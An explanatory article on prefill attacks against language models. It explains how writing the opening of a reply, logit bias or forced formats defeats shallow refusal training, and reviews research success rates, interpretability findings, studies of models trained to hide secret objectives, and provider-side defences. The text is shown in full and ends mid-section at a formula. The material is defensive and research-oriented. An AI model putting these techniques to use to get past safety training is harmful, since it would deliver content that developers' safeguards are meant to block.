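# Steering a language model's output through prefilled replies and decoding settings, and how to detect it

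## How a reply is generated and who controls each part

A large language model is a program that takes text and computes how likely each possible next piece of text is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Developers train the models to refuse some requests, such as those for help building weapons, but a model produces a refusal piece by piece, like any other text. Someone who can write the first words of the reply, change how the software picks the next word, or rule out certain words can therefore often get an answer where the model would normally have refused. Programmers use the same controls for ordinary purposes, mostly to get output in a format that other software can read.

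### One token at a time

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, from a fixed vocabulary. For gpt-oss, a pair of models that OpenAI released in August 2025, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) puts the size of that vocabulary at 201,088 tokens. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. The software that runs the model draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and feeds the longer text back in. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, describe the draw of the t-th token of a reply with the distribution

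P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is everything before the reply, including the user's request; the y's are the reply's tokens; and the bar means "given". Each token depends on all the earlier ones. Ordinary generation never goes back to replace a token, so even if a model writes that it wants to reconsider, the earlier tokens remain in the reply.

Suppose a user asks for the details of a desk lamp as JSON, a data format in which a record opens with a curly brace. The model might assign these probabilities, invented for this example, to the first token of its reply: "Here" 60%, the brace 25%, "The" 10% and "I" 5%. If the software draws "Here", a polite introduction follows and the data come later, possibly in an unusable form. If it draws the brace, the next token is almost certainly the quotation mark that opens the first field name.

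Several settings change how the next token is drawn without changing the model. Temperature sharpens or flattens the probability distribution. The software divides each token's raw score, called its logit, by the temperature before converting the scores to probabilities, so values below 1 favour the most likely tokens and values above 1 raise the probability of unlikely ones. Top-k keeps only the k most likely tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Logit bias raises or lowers a chosen token's logit by a fixed amount. Constrained decoding forbids, at each step, every token that would break a required format. The effects on the lamp example are as follows.

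| Setting | Chance that the reply opens with the brace |
|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 25% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 14% |
| Temperature 2 | 28% |
| Top-k with k = 2 | 29% |
| Top-p with p = 0.9 | 26% |
| Logit bias of +3 on the brace | 87% |
| Constrained decoding, JSON only | 100% |

The sampling settings (temperature, top-k and top-p) don't change how the model ranks tokens. Logit bias and constrained decoding can move a low-ranked token to the top, which is close to writing the token oneself. *Prefilling the Reasoning Channel* (Brůna, Bridges and Ek, 2026) therefore lists logit bias as one of several ways to deliver the same attack, and argues that blocking one of them is necessary but not sufficient.

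### Turns, channels and the lack of memory

A language model receives a chat as a single sequence of tokens. A chat template builds this sequence from the separate messages by placing control tokens, markers reserved for this purpose, around each one. *Chat templates*, part of Hugging Face's documentation for a widely used software library, compares two models that share the same base model but use different markers; either would perform far worse with the wrong ones. The template normally ends with a marker that opens the assistant turn, the part of the conversation that the model treats as its own writing. Without that marker, some models continue the user's message instead of replying to it.

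Reasoning models work through a problem in a separate stretch of text, the reasoning channel, before writing the answer. The template for gpt-oss has three channels, for reasoning, tool calls and the answer the user sees. The programmer Ronacher (2026) points out in *What Is Reasoning* that the reasoning channel contains ordinary text. The model emits a marker, and a parser sends the text after it to a different place. Some software writes the marker itself to switch reasoning on or off, so it has already started the assistant turn before a user adds any prefill.

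The model retains nothing between requests. The conversation seems continuous because the software resubmits the whole history each time, as Brůna and colleagues explain. Customers may write earlier assistant messages themselves, according to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the current guide to the company's programming interface (API). The model then computes its next token from those messages exactly as it would from its own, since it has no record to compare them with. It does have indirect evidence, such as a style or an opinion unlike its own, and Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, found that some recent models sometimes notice that they didn't write a message.

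### Prefilling

To prefill a reply is to place text at the start of the assistant turn and let the model continue it. The software leaves out the marker that would end the message, so the model's first token attaches directly to the supplied text. If someone supplies the first k tokens, then the first token that the model contributes follows the rule

yₖ₊₁ ~ P( · | x, y₁, …, yₖ)

The tilde means "drawn from", the dot stands for every token in the vocabulary, and k is the prefill depth. The model and the calculation are the same as in the ordinary formula, and only the source of the first k tokens differs. In the lamp example, a developer who prefills the brace (k = 1) skips the draw in which "Here" had a 60% chance. The model still generates the remaining tokens, and it could write prose after the opening brace, but this is very unlikely.

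According to Hugging Face, prefilling a reasoning model's answer closes the reasoning channel before generation starts, so the model answers without any reasoning of its own, while prefilling the reasoning channel leaves it open for the model to continue.

Engineers also use "prefill" in an unrelated sense, for the stage in which a model processes the prompt and stores intermediate results to save time later. Li, Hu and colleagues clear up this possible confusion in *Prefill-Based Jailbreak* (2025).

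### What developers and researchers use it for

Developers commonly use prefills to control formatting. An earlier guide from Anthropic recommended prefilling an opening brace to make Claude skip its introduction and output JSON directly. It also recommended prefilling a character's name in square brackets to keep the model in a role after dozens of turns. Anthropic's current example prefills "The answer is (" and limits the reply to one token, so the model answers a multiple-choice question with a single letter. Developers can request the same results in a system prompt, the standing instructions they put before the conversation, but that does not guarantee them.

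Safety researchers use prefills to put a model into situations it would rarely reach on its own. Wang and colleagues describe evaluations in which the tester writes harmful actions into a model's earlier turns and checks whether the model continues them. They also describe protocols that supervise an untrusted model by editing or replacing its output partway through a task.

A prefill can also get a model to reveal information it conceals. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to act on a secret while denying that they had one. One model gave hints about a hidden word, another followed an encoded instruction, and a third tailored its advice to the user's gender. None revealed its secret when asked directly. When the researchers began the reply with "My secret is:", the model had to complete the sentence. Such prefills were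 among the most effective techniques in all three settings, ahead of methods that read the model's internal activations. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) applies the technique to models that withhold politically sensitive facts, using both fixed openings and openings written for each question.

The technique has limits as an auditing tool. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) gave GPT-4.1 a hidden objective, told it to keep the objective confidential, and then tried to extract it. They could not prefill the reply through OpenAI's interface, so they planted an admission in an earlier assistant turn and asked follow-up questions. This recovered no details of the objective in any of four tasks. They consider a planted earlier turn the weaker method. This may be because the template has the model start a new message after a completed turn,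 rather than continue an unfinished sentence as it would after a true prefill.

### Refusal training and two threat models

A model trained only to predict text has no particular habit of refusing requests. To add one, developers train it further on example conversations, then adjust it towards replies that human raters or another model preferred. For requests the developer wants declined, the preferred reply is a refusal. OpenAI trained gpt-oss with a method called deliberative alignment, in which the model learns to reason about a written safety policy before it answers. According to Struppek and colleagues, this sort of training often puts a high probability on refusal tokens immediately after a harmful request. The training changes probabilities but adds no separate mechanism for blocking replies, and a prefill occupies the positions where the refusal would have begun.

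How much an attacker can do depends on who runs the model. A user of a hosted service controls only what the interface accepts, which in a chat application is usually the text of their own messages. A customer using an application programming interface (API) may also be able to write earlier turns, choose sampling settings and, with some models, write the start of the reply. Brůna and colleagues assume that the attacker is an API customer who knows the message template but has no access to the model's weights (its numerical parameters). The OpenAI endpoints they describe ignore a supplied assistant turn, whereas DeepSeek's API lets customers write into the reasoning channel. The provider can also filter requests and replies on its own servers, where the customer cannot interfere.

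Someone running an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, controls the template, every turn, every token, the sampling settings and the weights. Filters help little because that person can switch them off. OpenAI acknowledges in the gpt-oss model card that it cannot add safeguards or revoke access after release.

What a user can control depends on how the model is served, not on whether it is open or closed. Vega, Chaudhary and colleagues (2023) note in *Bypassing the Safety Training of Open-Source LLMs with Priming Attacks* that a service is protected from prefills if it applies the template on its own server and puts the user's text only in the user turn, whichever model it runs. A company that offers gpt-oss can therefore limit its customers to the narrower set of controls, but it cannot stop them from downloading the same model and running it elsewhere.

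### How prefilling differs from jailbreak prompts and edited weights

In a prompt-based jailbreak, the attacker rewrites the request and leaves the reply to the model. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, studied attackers who could use a chat window but could not alter the system prompt or the message history. One of their methods, prefix injection, is similar to prefilling. The prompt asks the model to begin its answer with a cheerful, harmless-looking phrase after which a refusal would be odd. GPT-4 stopped giving harmful answers when the researchers replaced this phrase with a plain greeting. Prefix injection works only if the model follows the instruction, which it can decline to do, whereas a prefill puts the opening words directly into the reply.

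The methods also differ in speed. Vega and colleagues estimate that searching for an effective adversarial prompt by optimisation takes one to two hours per request, while generating a prefill automatically takes about a second. A model that resists prefilling and prompt-based attacks separately may still fail when they are combined. Li, Hu and colleagues tested 520 harmful requests, using another language model to judge the answers. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the attack success rate, meaning the share of requests that got a harmful answer, was 12% for a fixed prefill alone, 38% for a method that rewrites the prompt, and 73% for the two together.

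An attacker can also edit the weights of an open-weight model, either by retraining it on a few harmful examples or by removing the internal feature that drives refusals. The result is a different model that complies from then on. Prefilling leaves the weights unchanged, needs no training and affects only the reply in which it occurs.

### From priming attacks to the present

In December 2023, Vega and colleagues first described prefilling as an attack in the research literature, calling such attacks "priming attacks". Earlier work had assumed that the attacker must follow the chat template. Vega and colleagues assumed only that the attacker can get a next-token prediction for any input, which is true of every open-weight model. They used a helper model to write openings that signalled agreement and broke off mid-sentence, just before the requested content. Without an attack, the 7-billion-parameter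 chat version of Meta's Llama 2 complied with at most 0.4% of 485 harmful requests. With the priming text, it complied with 66% according to an automatic classifier and 91% when a person read the replies. A bare expression of agreement, without the half-finished sentence, reached 35% by the human count. These figures count a reply as compliant even if it was vague or possibly wrong.

Li, Hu and colleagues extended the attack to hosted services in 2025, testing six models whose interfaces accepted a prefill. Struppek and colleagues then tested 23 kinds of prefill on 50 open-weight models and found that every model gave harmful answers to some of them. In September 2026, Brůna and colleagues planted text in the reasoning channel and found that it had almost no effect unless a prefilled answer followed it.

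The number of defences has also grown. *J-Anchor* (November 2026) lists methods that train a model to recover from a harmful opening, modify the probabilities during decoding, or steer the model's internal activations towards refusal. Anthropic has withdrawn prefilling from its newer models, and only Claude 4.5 and earlier versions still accept a prefill.

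## Why the first tokens decide whether a model refuses

Most safety training changes how a reply begins but little of what follows. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) calls this pattern shallow safety alignment and uses it to explain several attacks that researchers had studied separately. The paper compares aligned models, which have had refusal training, with their base models, which have not. Alignment is shallow if it changes the base model's probabilities mainly over the first few tokens of a reply, just enough to produce a refusal. A deeply aligned model would return to refusing even after a harmful opening.

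### Where aligned and base models differ

Refusals nearly always start the same way. Given 330 harmful test requests, the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Google's Gemma 7B opened with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. To test the effect of such openings alone, Qi and colleagues prefilled them in the base versions of both models. The Llama 2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests without a prefill, but to only 2.1% when its reply began "I apologize, but I cannot". The same words cut the Gemma base model's rate from 85.4% to 1.0%. With "I apologize" alone, both models still gave harmful answers to about 14% of the requests.

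The base models had no safety training, but they had learned from ordinary text that people who start by refusing rarely go on to comply. A developer can therefore make a model look safe by raising the probability of the first few words of a refusal, without changing how the model would continue a harmful answer.

To check whether real safety training had taken this shortcut, Qi and colleagues measured the per-token KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence, which expresses how much two models' next-token probabilities differ at one position. At position k it is

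Dₖ = Σᵥ P_aligned(v | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁) · log [ P_aligned(v | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁) / P_base(v | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁) ]

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary and is zero when the two models give every token the same probability. As an invented example, suppose only two tokens are possible. If the aligned model gives the refusing token a probability of 98% and the base model gives it 10%, the divergence is about 2.2. If a few tokens later the probabilities are 6% and 5%, the divergence is about 0.001.

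The aligned model and a model with no safety training received the same text, a harmful request followed by part of a harmful answer that the researchers had prepared. For both Llama and Gemma, the two models' predictions diverged much more over the first few tokens of the answer than over later ones, where they were close.

The success rate of prefills follows the same curve. Prefilling five tokens of the harmful answer raised the attack success rate against the Llama 2 chat model from near zero to 42%. Ten tokens raised it to 52%, and forty to only 57%. Retraining the model on refusals that follow a harmful opening reduced all these rates to below 5%.

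Experiments with fine-tuning (further training on a small dataset) support the same conclusion. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the chat model on 100 harmful examples, six updates raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%, and its probabilities changed most at the first tokens. They then repeated the full fine-tuning with a penalty that discouraged changes mainly at the first five positions. The final attack success rate was 4.6% with the penalty and 88.9% without it. This is stronger evidence than the divergence curve because the researchers intervened on the early positions and the outcome changed.

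### The arithmetic of a supplied opening

The probability of a whole reply is the probability of its opening multiplied by the probability of the rest given that opening. Suppose a model begins a harmful answer with probability 0.001 and, having begun, completes it with probability 0.9:

0.001 × 0.9 = 0.0009

Fewer than one reply in a thousand is harmful, so the model would probably pass an ordinary safety test. But the model writes the opening itself with a probability of only 0.001, and when someone supplies it, the probability of a harmful answer rises to 0.9.

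A second model might also begin a harmful answer with probability 0.001 but complete it with probability only 0.05, so its overall probability of giving one is 0.00005. Without a prefill, both models look almost perfectly safe, and a tester would need thousands of samples to tell them apart. With a prefill, the first gives harmful answers 90% of the time and the second 5%.

Given the same numbers, repeated sampling can succeed without any prefill. In 1,000 independent attempts, the first model would have about a 59% chance of producing at least one harmful answer. Raising the temperature can reduce the number of attempts needed by making unlikely openings more common. Attacks that append an optimised string of characters to the request also target the opening, usually by searching for a string that makes an agreeable first phrase likely.

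### Why training leaves later positions alone

People who write example replies for supervised training don't begin with harmful instructions and then refuse halfway through, so the model sees no examples of recovering from a harmful opening. Reinforcement learning scores replies that the model itself writes. Once the model opens almost every reply to a harmful request with a refusal, it rarely writes a harmful opening, so it rarely receives a penalty for what follows one. Qi and colleagues offered both explanations informally, and two papers from 2026 developed them mathematically.

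Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, analyses training that minimises the expected harm of a reply while keeping the model close to its base version. Let hₜ be the expected harm of the finished reply, given its first t tokens. The gradient is the signal that tells the training procedure how to adjust the model's parameters θ. Young proves that position t contributes this much to the gradient of expected harm:

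gₜ = E[ Cov( hₜ , ∇θ log Pθ(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ) ]

The covariance measures whether the tokens that training could make more or less likely at this position also raise or lower the expected harm. Suppose the expected harm is 0.01 for a reply that opens with a refusal and 0.95 for one that opens with agreement. Training then acts strongly on the choice of opening. If every possible twentieth token leaves the expected harm, hₜ, at 0.01, the covariance is zero and training doesn't favor any token over another. Young uses the term "harm horizon" for the point after which nothing changes the outcome. Where later tokens still matter slightly, the training signal is weak but not zero.

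The formula averages over replies the model would write, so openings it almost never writes get almost no weight. This matches the informal argument about reinforcement learning. The proof assumes that early tokens determine whether a reply is harmful. It also assumes that the measure of harm is fixed and known, whereas real training uses an imperfect estimate of harm.

A language model uses the same parameters at every position, so an update meant for the first token also alters later ones. Young shows that these side effects are unrelated to harm. An aligned model might therefore differ from its base model late in a reply without being more likely to recover from a harmful opening. Testing how deep the alignment goes requires measuring the probability of recovery as well as the divergence.

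Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, explain the supervised case and a common method that trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. A base model can already finish a refusal that someone else has started. Training rewards the model for assigning a high probability to each token of the refusal, so it changes little where the probability is already high. In two Llama base models, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions and then levelled off, both in refusals and in harmful answers. Their proof assumes that this probability comes close to 1, but they count values of around 0.5 as high for open-ended text, where many wordings would do. The theorem therefore describes an idealised version of what they measured.

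*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) adds that early tokens influence more terms of the training objective because they form part of the context for every later prediction. This is true of all language-model training, so it may explain a general bias towards early positions, but not why safety behaviour in particular fades so soon.

Other training methods produce a different pattern. *SAVeR²* (2026) trains reasoning models to reason about safety, and reports a divergence that stays high well into the reply on harmful requests and low on general ones. Given Young's warning, that curve alone doesn't show that the model would recover from a prefill. *ShallowDefend* (2026) has the model write an assessment before it decides. The divergence spreads across the assessment, peaks near the token that states the decision and then fades. Overwriting that token still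 made replies safer or less safe, although training also made the text after it harder to steer.

### What happens inside a prefilled model

The divergence between two models shows where training had an effect, but not what goes wrong inside an aligned model when someone prefills its reply. The model might no longer represent the request as harmful, or it might still do so and answer anyway. Kwon (2026) studied this question in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, using four small open-weight models: two versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, Hugging Face's SmolLM2 and Microsoft's Phi-3-mini. Prefilling a short, agreeable opening cut the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's refusal rate on harmful requests from 100% to 3%.

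Kwon first trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to separate harmful requests from harmless ones using the model's internal activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the reply. In the Qwen model, harmful requests scored 0.975 on average when the model answered them after a prefill and 0.966 when it refused them. Harmless requests scored 0.055. A token's activations depend only on that token and earlier ones, so a prefill cannot change anything computed over the prompt, including these scores. This is also why such probes are useful as monitors. The informative result is that the model complied even though it represented the requests as strongly harmful.

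That representation still had some influence. When Kwon tried a weaker opening, the model refused 41 requests and answered 29. The probe's score then predicted only moderately well which requests the model would refuse, with an accuracy measure between 0.63 and 0.72, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Next, Kwon put the harm signal back at chosen points as the model wrote its reply, by adding the direction in the model's activations that separates harmful from harmless requests. The experiment covered the prefill and the next 18 tokens. Its "first half" was the prefill plus about seven generated tokens, which is only the start of a full answer. Adding the signal there restored refusals to 42%, as much as adding it throughout. Adding it in the second half restored them to only 6%, even at double strength, and adding it at a single token at the start of the reply restored them to only 9%.

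Some of this effect came simply from disturbing the model. In a related run, the harm direction restored 48% of refusals, while random directions of the same size restored 14%. Kwon also completely replaced the activations at the start of the reply, and refusals returned to 100%. But activations taken from harmless requests had the same effect, so Kwon did not count that result as evidence about harm.

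Shifting the model's activations toward those of a refusal worked better than using the harm direction. Kwon averaged the activations over the early part of replies without a prefill, which were all refusals, and did the same for prefilled replies. The difference between the two averages represents the shift from complying to refusing. Kwon calculated it from 260 requests and added it to the activations during the first half of prefilled replies to 100 other requests. Refusals returned to 74%, compared with 0% for a random change of the same size. On harmless requests with the same prefill, refusals rose only from 12% to 18%. The procedure restored 69% in Phi-3-mini.

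In the last intervention, Kwon blocked attention from the early generated tokens to the prefill. Attention is the mechanism through which a model draws on earlier tokens when it computes a new one. Refusals rose from 3% to 24%, and harmful content fell from 51% of replies to 18%. When Kwon blocked an equal amount of attention to other parts of the prompt as a control, refusals were at 1% and harmful content at 50%. The model computes the first generated token at the last position of the prefill, so the intervention couldn't affect that token. The experiment therefore only tests what makes a harmful answer continue after its first token.

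The table gives the share of harmful requests that the Qwen model refused after each intervention. Without one, the prefill left at most 7%.

| Intervention during the prefilled reply | First half | Second half | Whole window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm direction added | 42% | 6% (double strength) | 41% |
| Refusal state added | 74% | no figure | 78% |
| Attention to the prefill blocked | 24% | 4% | 29% |

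### Ordinary continuation or a disabled safety mechanism

If a model starts refusing again when the prefill loses its influence, the prefill might have been suppressing a safety mechanism that then recovered. Or the model might just have been continuing the prefilled text, and went back to refusing when it could no longer use that text.

To distinguish between these possibilities, Kwon repeated the attention experiment on the base version of the Qwen model, which has had no safety training and so has no trained refusal mechanism for a prefill to suppress. Blocking attention to the prefill still cut harmful content from 64% of replies to 25%, while the control left it at 64%. In the 7-billion-parameter base model, the harmful share fell from 68% to 30%, compared with 66% in the control. The prefill therefore continues to influence the reply through something the model learned from predicting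 text, before any safety training.

The content of the opening matters too. When Kwon prefilled an equally agreeable phrase that introduced a poem, none of the replies contained harmful instructions, compared with 47% for the usual opening. The model continues with whatever the opening introduces, so agreement alone doesn't produce harmful content.

Safety training leaves a small tendency to refuse even after a prefill. When Kwon blocked attention to the prefill, harmful continuations became less likely in both models, but the chat model moved about eight times as much of the freed probability to refusal tokens as the base model did. Kwon could not determine whether the prefill actively suppresses this tendency. Blocking attention restored refusals in only about a quarter of cases, so other routes through the network must help to sustain the harmful answer. Ordinary continuation is the best-supported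 explanation for most of the effect, but it does not explain all of it.

If continuation is the main cause, a harmful passage should redirect a reply even when it comes after a refusal. Lyu and colleagues tested this by cutting off refusals at random points, inserting a short harmful passage and letting the model continue. The attack success rate exceeded 75% for both Llama 2 7B Chat and Gemma 2 9B, and a passage of ten tokens could be enough. The first tokens are decisive in ordinary use because they normally set the reply's direction, but an opening refusal does not protect the rest of the reply from someone who can insert text later in it.

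Kwon's evidence comes mostly from models of 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, and only Qwen2.5-1.5B and Phi-3-mini received all the main interventions. The results are less clear in larger models. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen chat model still refused 24% of requests after the prefill, and blocking attention reduced its harmful content but did not clearly bring back refusals. In a 14-billion-parameter Phi-3 model, the prefill lowered refusals from 100% to 15%. Nobody has yet repeated the full set of experiments on a model as large as those leading companies deploy.

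The harmful requests also all came from one collection, AdvBench, and were fairly uniform in style. The probe scored them 0.97 on average, but scored harmful requests with different wording only 0.49. The finding that the model represents a request as strongly harmful while answering it may therefore not hold for all wordings. Kwon did vary the opening, using six agreeable ones. The model refused between 0% and 37% of requests depending on the opening, and 7% or less with most of them.

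### Models that do not write from left to right

The models described so far write the first tokens of a reply first, but diffusion language models can fix tokens anywhere in the reply in an early step. They start with a reply of only blanks, predict a token for every blank at once, fix some of those predictions and repeat until the text is complete. Researchers have mainly studied two open-weight diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, to find out whether a token's position or when the model fixes it matters more for safety.

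Xie, Song and Luo (2025), in *Where to Start Alignment?*, concluded that the middle of the reply matters most. They fixed a phrase in LLaDA's reply before generation, either at the start or at the 40th, 80th, 120th or 160th token, and found that later positions produced more harmful answers. With a phrase at the start, the model often began by agreeing and then went back to refusing. With a phrase in the middle, it might open with a refusal and then abandon it to keep the text coherent. But the phrases at the start only expressed agreement, while those in the middle introduced another step of a procedure. Because position and content changed together, the experiment doesn't show which caused the difference.

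*Beyond Token Positions* (Wang, Shi et al., 2026) used the same agreeable phrase at every position and found the opposite order. The table shows the attack success rate for the chat versions of both models, with 128-token replies.

| Position of the phrase in the reply | LLaDA | Dream |
|---|---|---|
| No phrase | 1.3% | 1.9% |
| Start | 93.9% | 74.1% |
| One eighth of the way in | 71.9% | 31.6% |
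| One quarter | 51.1% | 20.5% |
| Halfway | 38.3% | 5.1% |
| Three quarters | 29.7% | 5.1% |

The reverse test gave a matching result. Placing a refusal at the start of the reply cut the rate of harmful answers from 86.3% to 7.7% in LLaDA's base model, while placing the same words three quarters of the way in cut it only to 41.9%. Because only the position varied, these results are better evidence about position than those of Xie and colleagues. A phrase implying that the model has already given several steps might still do more damage in the middle of a reply than a general expression of agreement. The two groups also used different test requests and judges.

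In a separate experiment, Wang, Shi and colleagues waited until a chosen step and then fixed a refusal word in place if it was the model's top prediction for some blank. In the base models, this reduced harmful answers if done within about the first eight steps but did little later. Refusal words were often among the predictions even when the final answer was harmful. In LLaDA, they were a top prediction in 98% of harmful answers, but the model fixed one in place in only 4% of them. They also persisted for an average of about 7 steps in harmful answers, compared with 21 in safe ones. *Toward Safer Diffusion Language Models* describes a corresponding weakness, where an agreeable token that appears partway through the process can steer even an aligned model towards a harmful reply.

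An attacker's ability to exploit this again depends on access. Xie and colleagues found that LLaDA fills in its replies roughly from left to right, though its design doesn't require it. When they optimised prompts to force a chosen phrase into the reply, they succeeded 33% of the time at the first token and 2% at the thirtieth. A person who can only send messages therefore has little influence over the middle of a reply, whereas someone who runs the model can write text into any position. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) addressed the second case in *A2D* by training LLaDA and Dream to produce an end-of-reply token wherever harmful content arises. When an attack supplied a template with blanks for the model to fill, this training reduced the success rate from over 80% to 1.3% for LLaDA and 0% for Dream.

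## Limiting what users can write or set

A company that runs a model on its own servers decides which parts of the model's input its customers can write and which settings they can change. If the server never passes a customer's opening words for the reply to the model, the model can't continue them. The defender's first task is to list every request field that can shape the reply and choose a rule for each. The server can accept the field, ignore it, reject the whole request with an error, or check the content and accept only what passes. A cautious set of rules for a public service might look like this.

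| Field | What it lets a customer do | Cautious rule |
|---|---|---|
| Last message, if written as the assistant | Write the opening of the reply | Reject |
| Reasoning text | Write the reasoning that the answer follows | Accept only unaltered text from the server |
| Earlier assistant turns | Show the model replies it never gave | Keep them on the server, or check them |
| Temperature, top-k, top-p | Make unlikely tokens more common | Fix them, or allow a range the provider has tested |
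| Logit bias | Raise or lower chosen tokens | Reject, or allow only for listed tokens |
| Output schema or forced tool call | Rule out other ways to begin | Check, and leave the model a way to decline |

Ignoring a field protects the model just as well as rejecting the request does, but developers find out that something has changed only if they get an error. Anthropic's interface returns an error if a request to Claude Sonnet 5.5 sets the temperature. OpenRouter, which forwards requests to many providers, says in its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* that it silently ignores the setting for the preceding version. An OpenRouter customer who relies on a low temperature for consistent answers would get no warning.

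### Assistant text and reasoning text

Claude models from version 4.6 onward reject requests that end with a partial assistant message. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* says the company's models now follow instructions well enough that most uses of prefilling are no longer necessary. It does not give safety as a reason.

OpenAI's two main chat endpoints (the addresses to which software sends requests) ignore a supplied assistant turn, and the company gives safety as its reason. In *Unwanted injection into new GPT-4o model system messages by OpenAI*, a thread begun in 2024 on the company's developer forum, an OpenAI engineer said prefilling was very useful but "gets around some of our policy/safety training". In *All of Ted Sanders's Comments + Replies*, Sanders gave the same reason on OpenAI's behalf and urged Anthropic to disable prefilling too. Anthropic still allowed it at the time,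 and someone there replied that the company believed its Constitutional Classifiers, which screen conversations for harmful content, could withstand prefills. Anthropic later adopted the restriction without citing that debate.

Both companies' rules leave a gap because they cover only the end of the conversation. Anthropic still lets customers write assistant messages earlier in it, and Li, Phuong and Tan used OpenAI's interface to insert one into GPT-4.1's history.

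A defender also can't assume that an endpoint continues supplied text just because it returns no error. Kien Do, a developer at the security company Trend Micro, classed GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure service as accepting prefills, but in the example Do printed, the model opened a new JSON object instead of finishing the one supplied. The endpoint may have passed the text on as a completed message. A defender can check this harmlessly by ending the request mid-word, for instance with an assistant message that reads "The primary colours are red, blue and yel". If the reply starts with "low", the model has continued the text.

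Providers need a separate rule for reasoning text, even if their interface has no field for it. Unlike DeepSeek's interface, the Claude and Gemini interfaces that Brůna and colleagues tested have no such field, so the researchers put an imitation reasoning block, with tags, inside the assistant text. Attacks on Gemini were more successful when this block preceded an ordinary prefill than when the prefill was used alone. Removing the reasoning field therefore achieves little if customers can still write the start of the reply. Stripping out the model's control tokens is not enough either, because ordinary text that looks like a reasoning block may also work.

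### Sampling settings, logit bias and forced formats

Anthropic has also been withdrawing control over sampling. It began rejecting non-default values of temperature, top-p and top-k with Claude Opus 4.7 and kept the rule for Opus 4.8. The table compares four other models, using Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide*, *Claude Haiku 5.5 migration guide* and *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). A forced tool call is a setting that makes the model call an outside function, such as a weather lookup, when it might otherwise have answered in words.

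| Model | Prefilled reply | Non-default sampling settings | Forced tool call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Accepted if reasoning is off | Temperature or top-p, but not both | Accepted |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Error | Accepted | Accepted |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Error | Error | Accepted, but the model skips its reasoning |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Error | Error | Error |

The migration guides give no reason for removing the sampling settings. They advise developers to steer the model through the prompt instead. The release notes show that these settings can interfere with other safeguards. Anthropic adds a watermark to text from Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the watermark might be missing if the customer has changed the settings.

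Fixing the temperature removes one way to make a rare harmful opening more common, but a customer can still repeat a request until one appears. Providers that limit sampling settings therefore also need to limit repeated requests.

Logit bias gives a customer more precise control, and allowing only negative values would not make it safe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model begins its reply to some request with a refusing token 98% of the time. A bias of −10 multiplies that token's weight by about 0.00005, which lowers its probability to roughly 0.2%, so the reply almost always starts with a different token. A service that needs logit bias to sort text into categories can accept it only for the category names.

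Forced tool calls and output schemas also determine how a reply can begin. On Claude Haiku 5.5, a forced call comes first in the response, with no reasoning before it. For Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic tells developers to let the model choose whether to call the tool, and to turn on a strict mode that makes any call match the required format. The model can then still answer in words, including to decline. Schemas should also allow a refusal, because one that doesn't can work much like a prefill.

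### One rule for every endpoint

A provider often offers the same model through more than one endpoint. Alongside its native endpoint, it may run a compatibility endpoint, which accepts requests in a competitor's format so that existing software works unchanged. Brůna and colleagues found that one provider had stopped accepting prefills at its native endpoint, but that its model still continued prefills sent to the compatibility endpoint. They tested that model through the compatibility endpoint and reported their findings to the affected companies in May 2026.

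Limits on what users can write or set are safest in the component that turns messages into the final token sequence, because every request has to go through it. A check in front of one endpoint protects only that endpoint, and the company must remember to copy it to each new one.

Whether users can prefill a reply also depends on where the model is hosted. When Do tested 11 models, Amazon's Bedrock service rejected requests to Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-R1 because the last message did not come from the user. Ollama, vLLM and TGI, three widely used programs for self-hosting models, do not check the order of messages by default. On Google's Vertex AI, Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted a prefill but Claude Opus 4.6 rejected one. A company that moves the same model to another host may therefore allow prefills again without noticing, so Do recommends testing for them even where the current host blocks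 them.

Software between the customer and the provider can also change a rule's effect. Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026) describes how its framework for building AI agents handles models that don't support prefilling. If a conversation ends with an assistant message, the framework adds a user message after it. The request then succeeds, and the assistant text reaches the model as a completed earlier turn, so the model starts a new message instead of continuing a sentence. This repairs broken applications, but it means the provider's rule doesn't keep the customer's text out of the model's input.

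### Keeping or authenticating earlier turns

Customers can alter earlier turns because most chat interfaces require them to send the whole conversation with every request. One remedy is to store the conversation on the server, so that each later request contains only the new messages. Anthropic introduced a test version of this, called message threads, in November 2026. Anthropic offers the feature to make requests smaller and replies start sooner, not as a security measure. To prevent planted turns, a service would also have to reject invented assistant messages in the first request and in every later one.

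The other remedy lets customers keep the conversation but makes changes detectable. A standard tool for this is a message authentication code, a short string that the server computes from the text and a secret key:

tag = MAC(K, s, m₁, …, mₙ)

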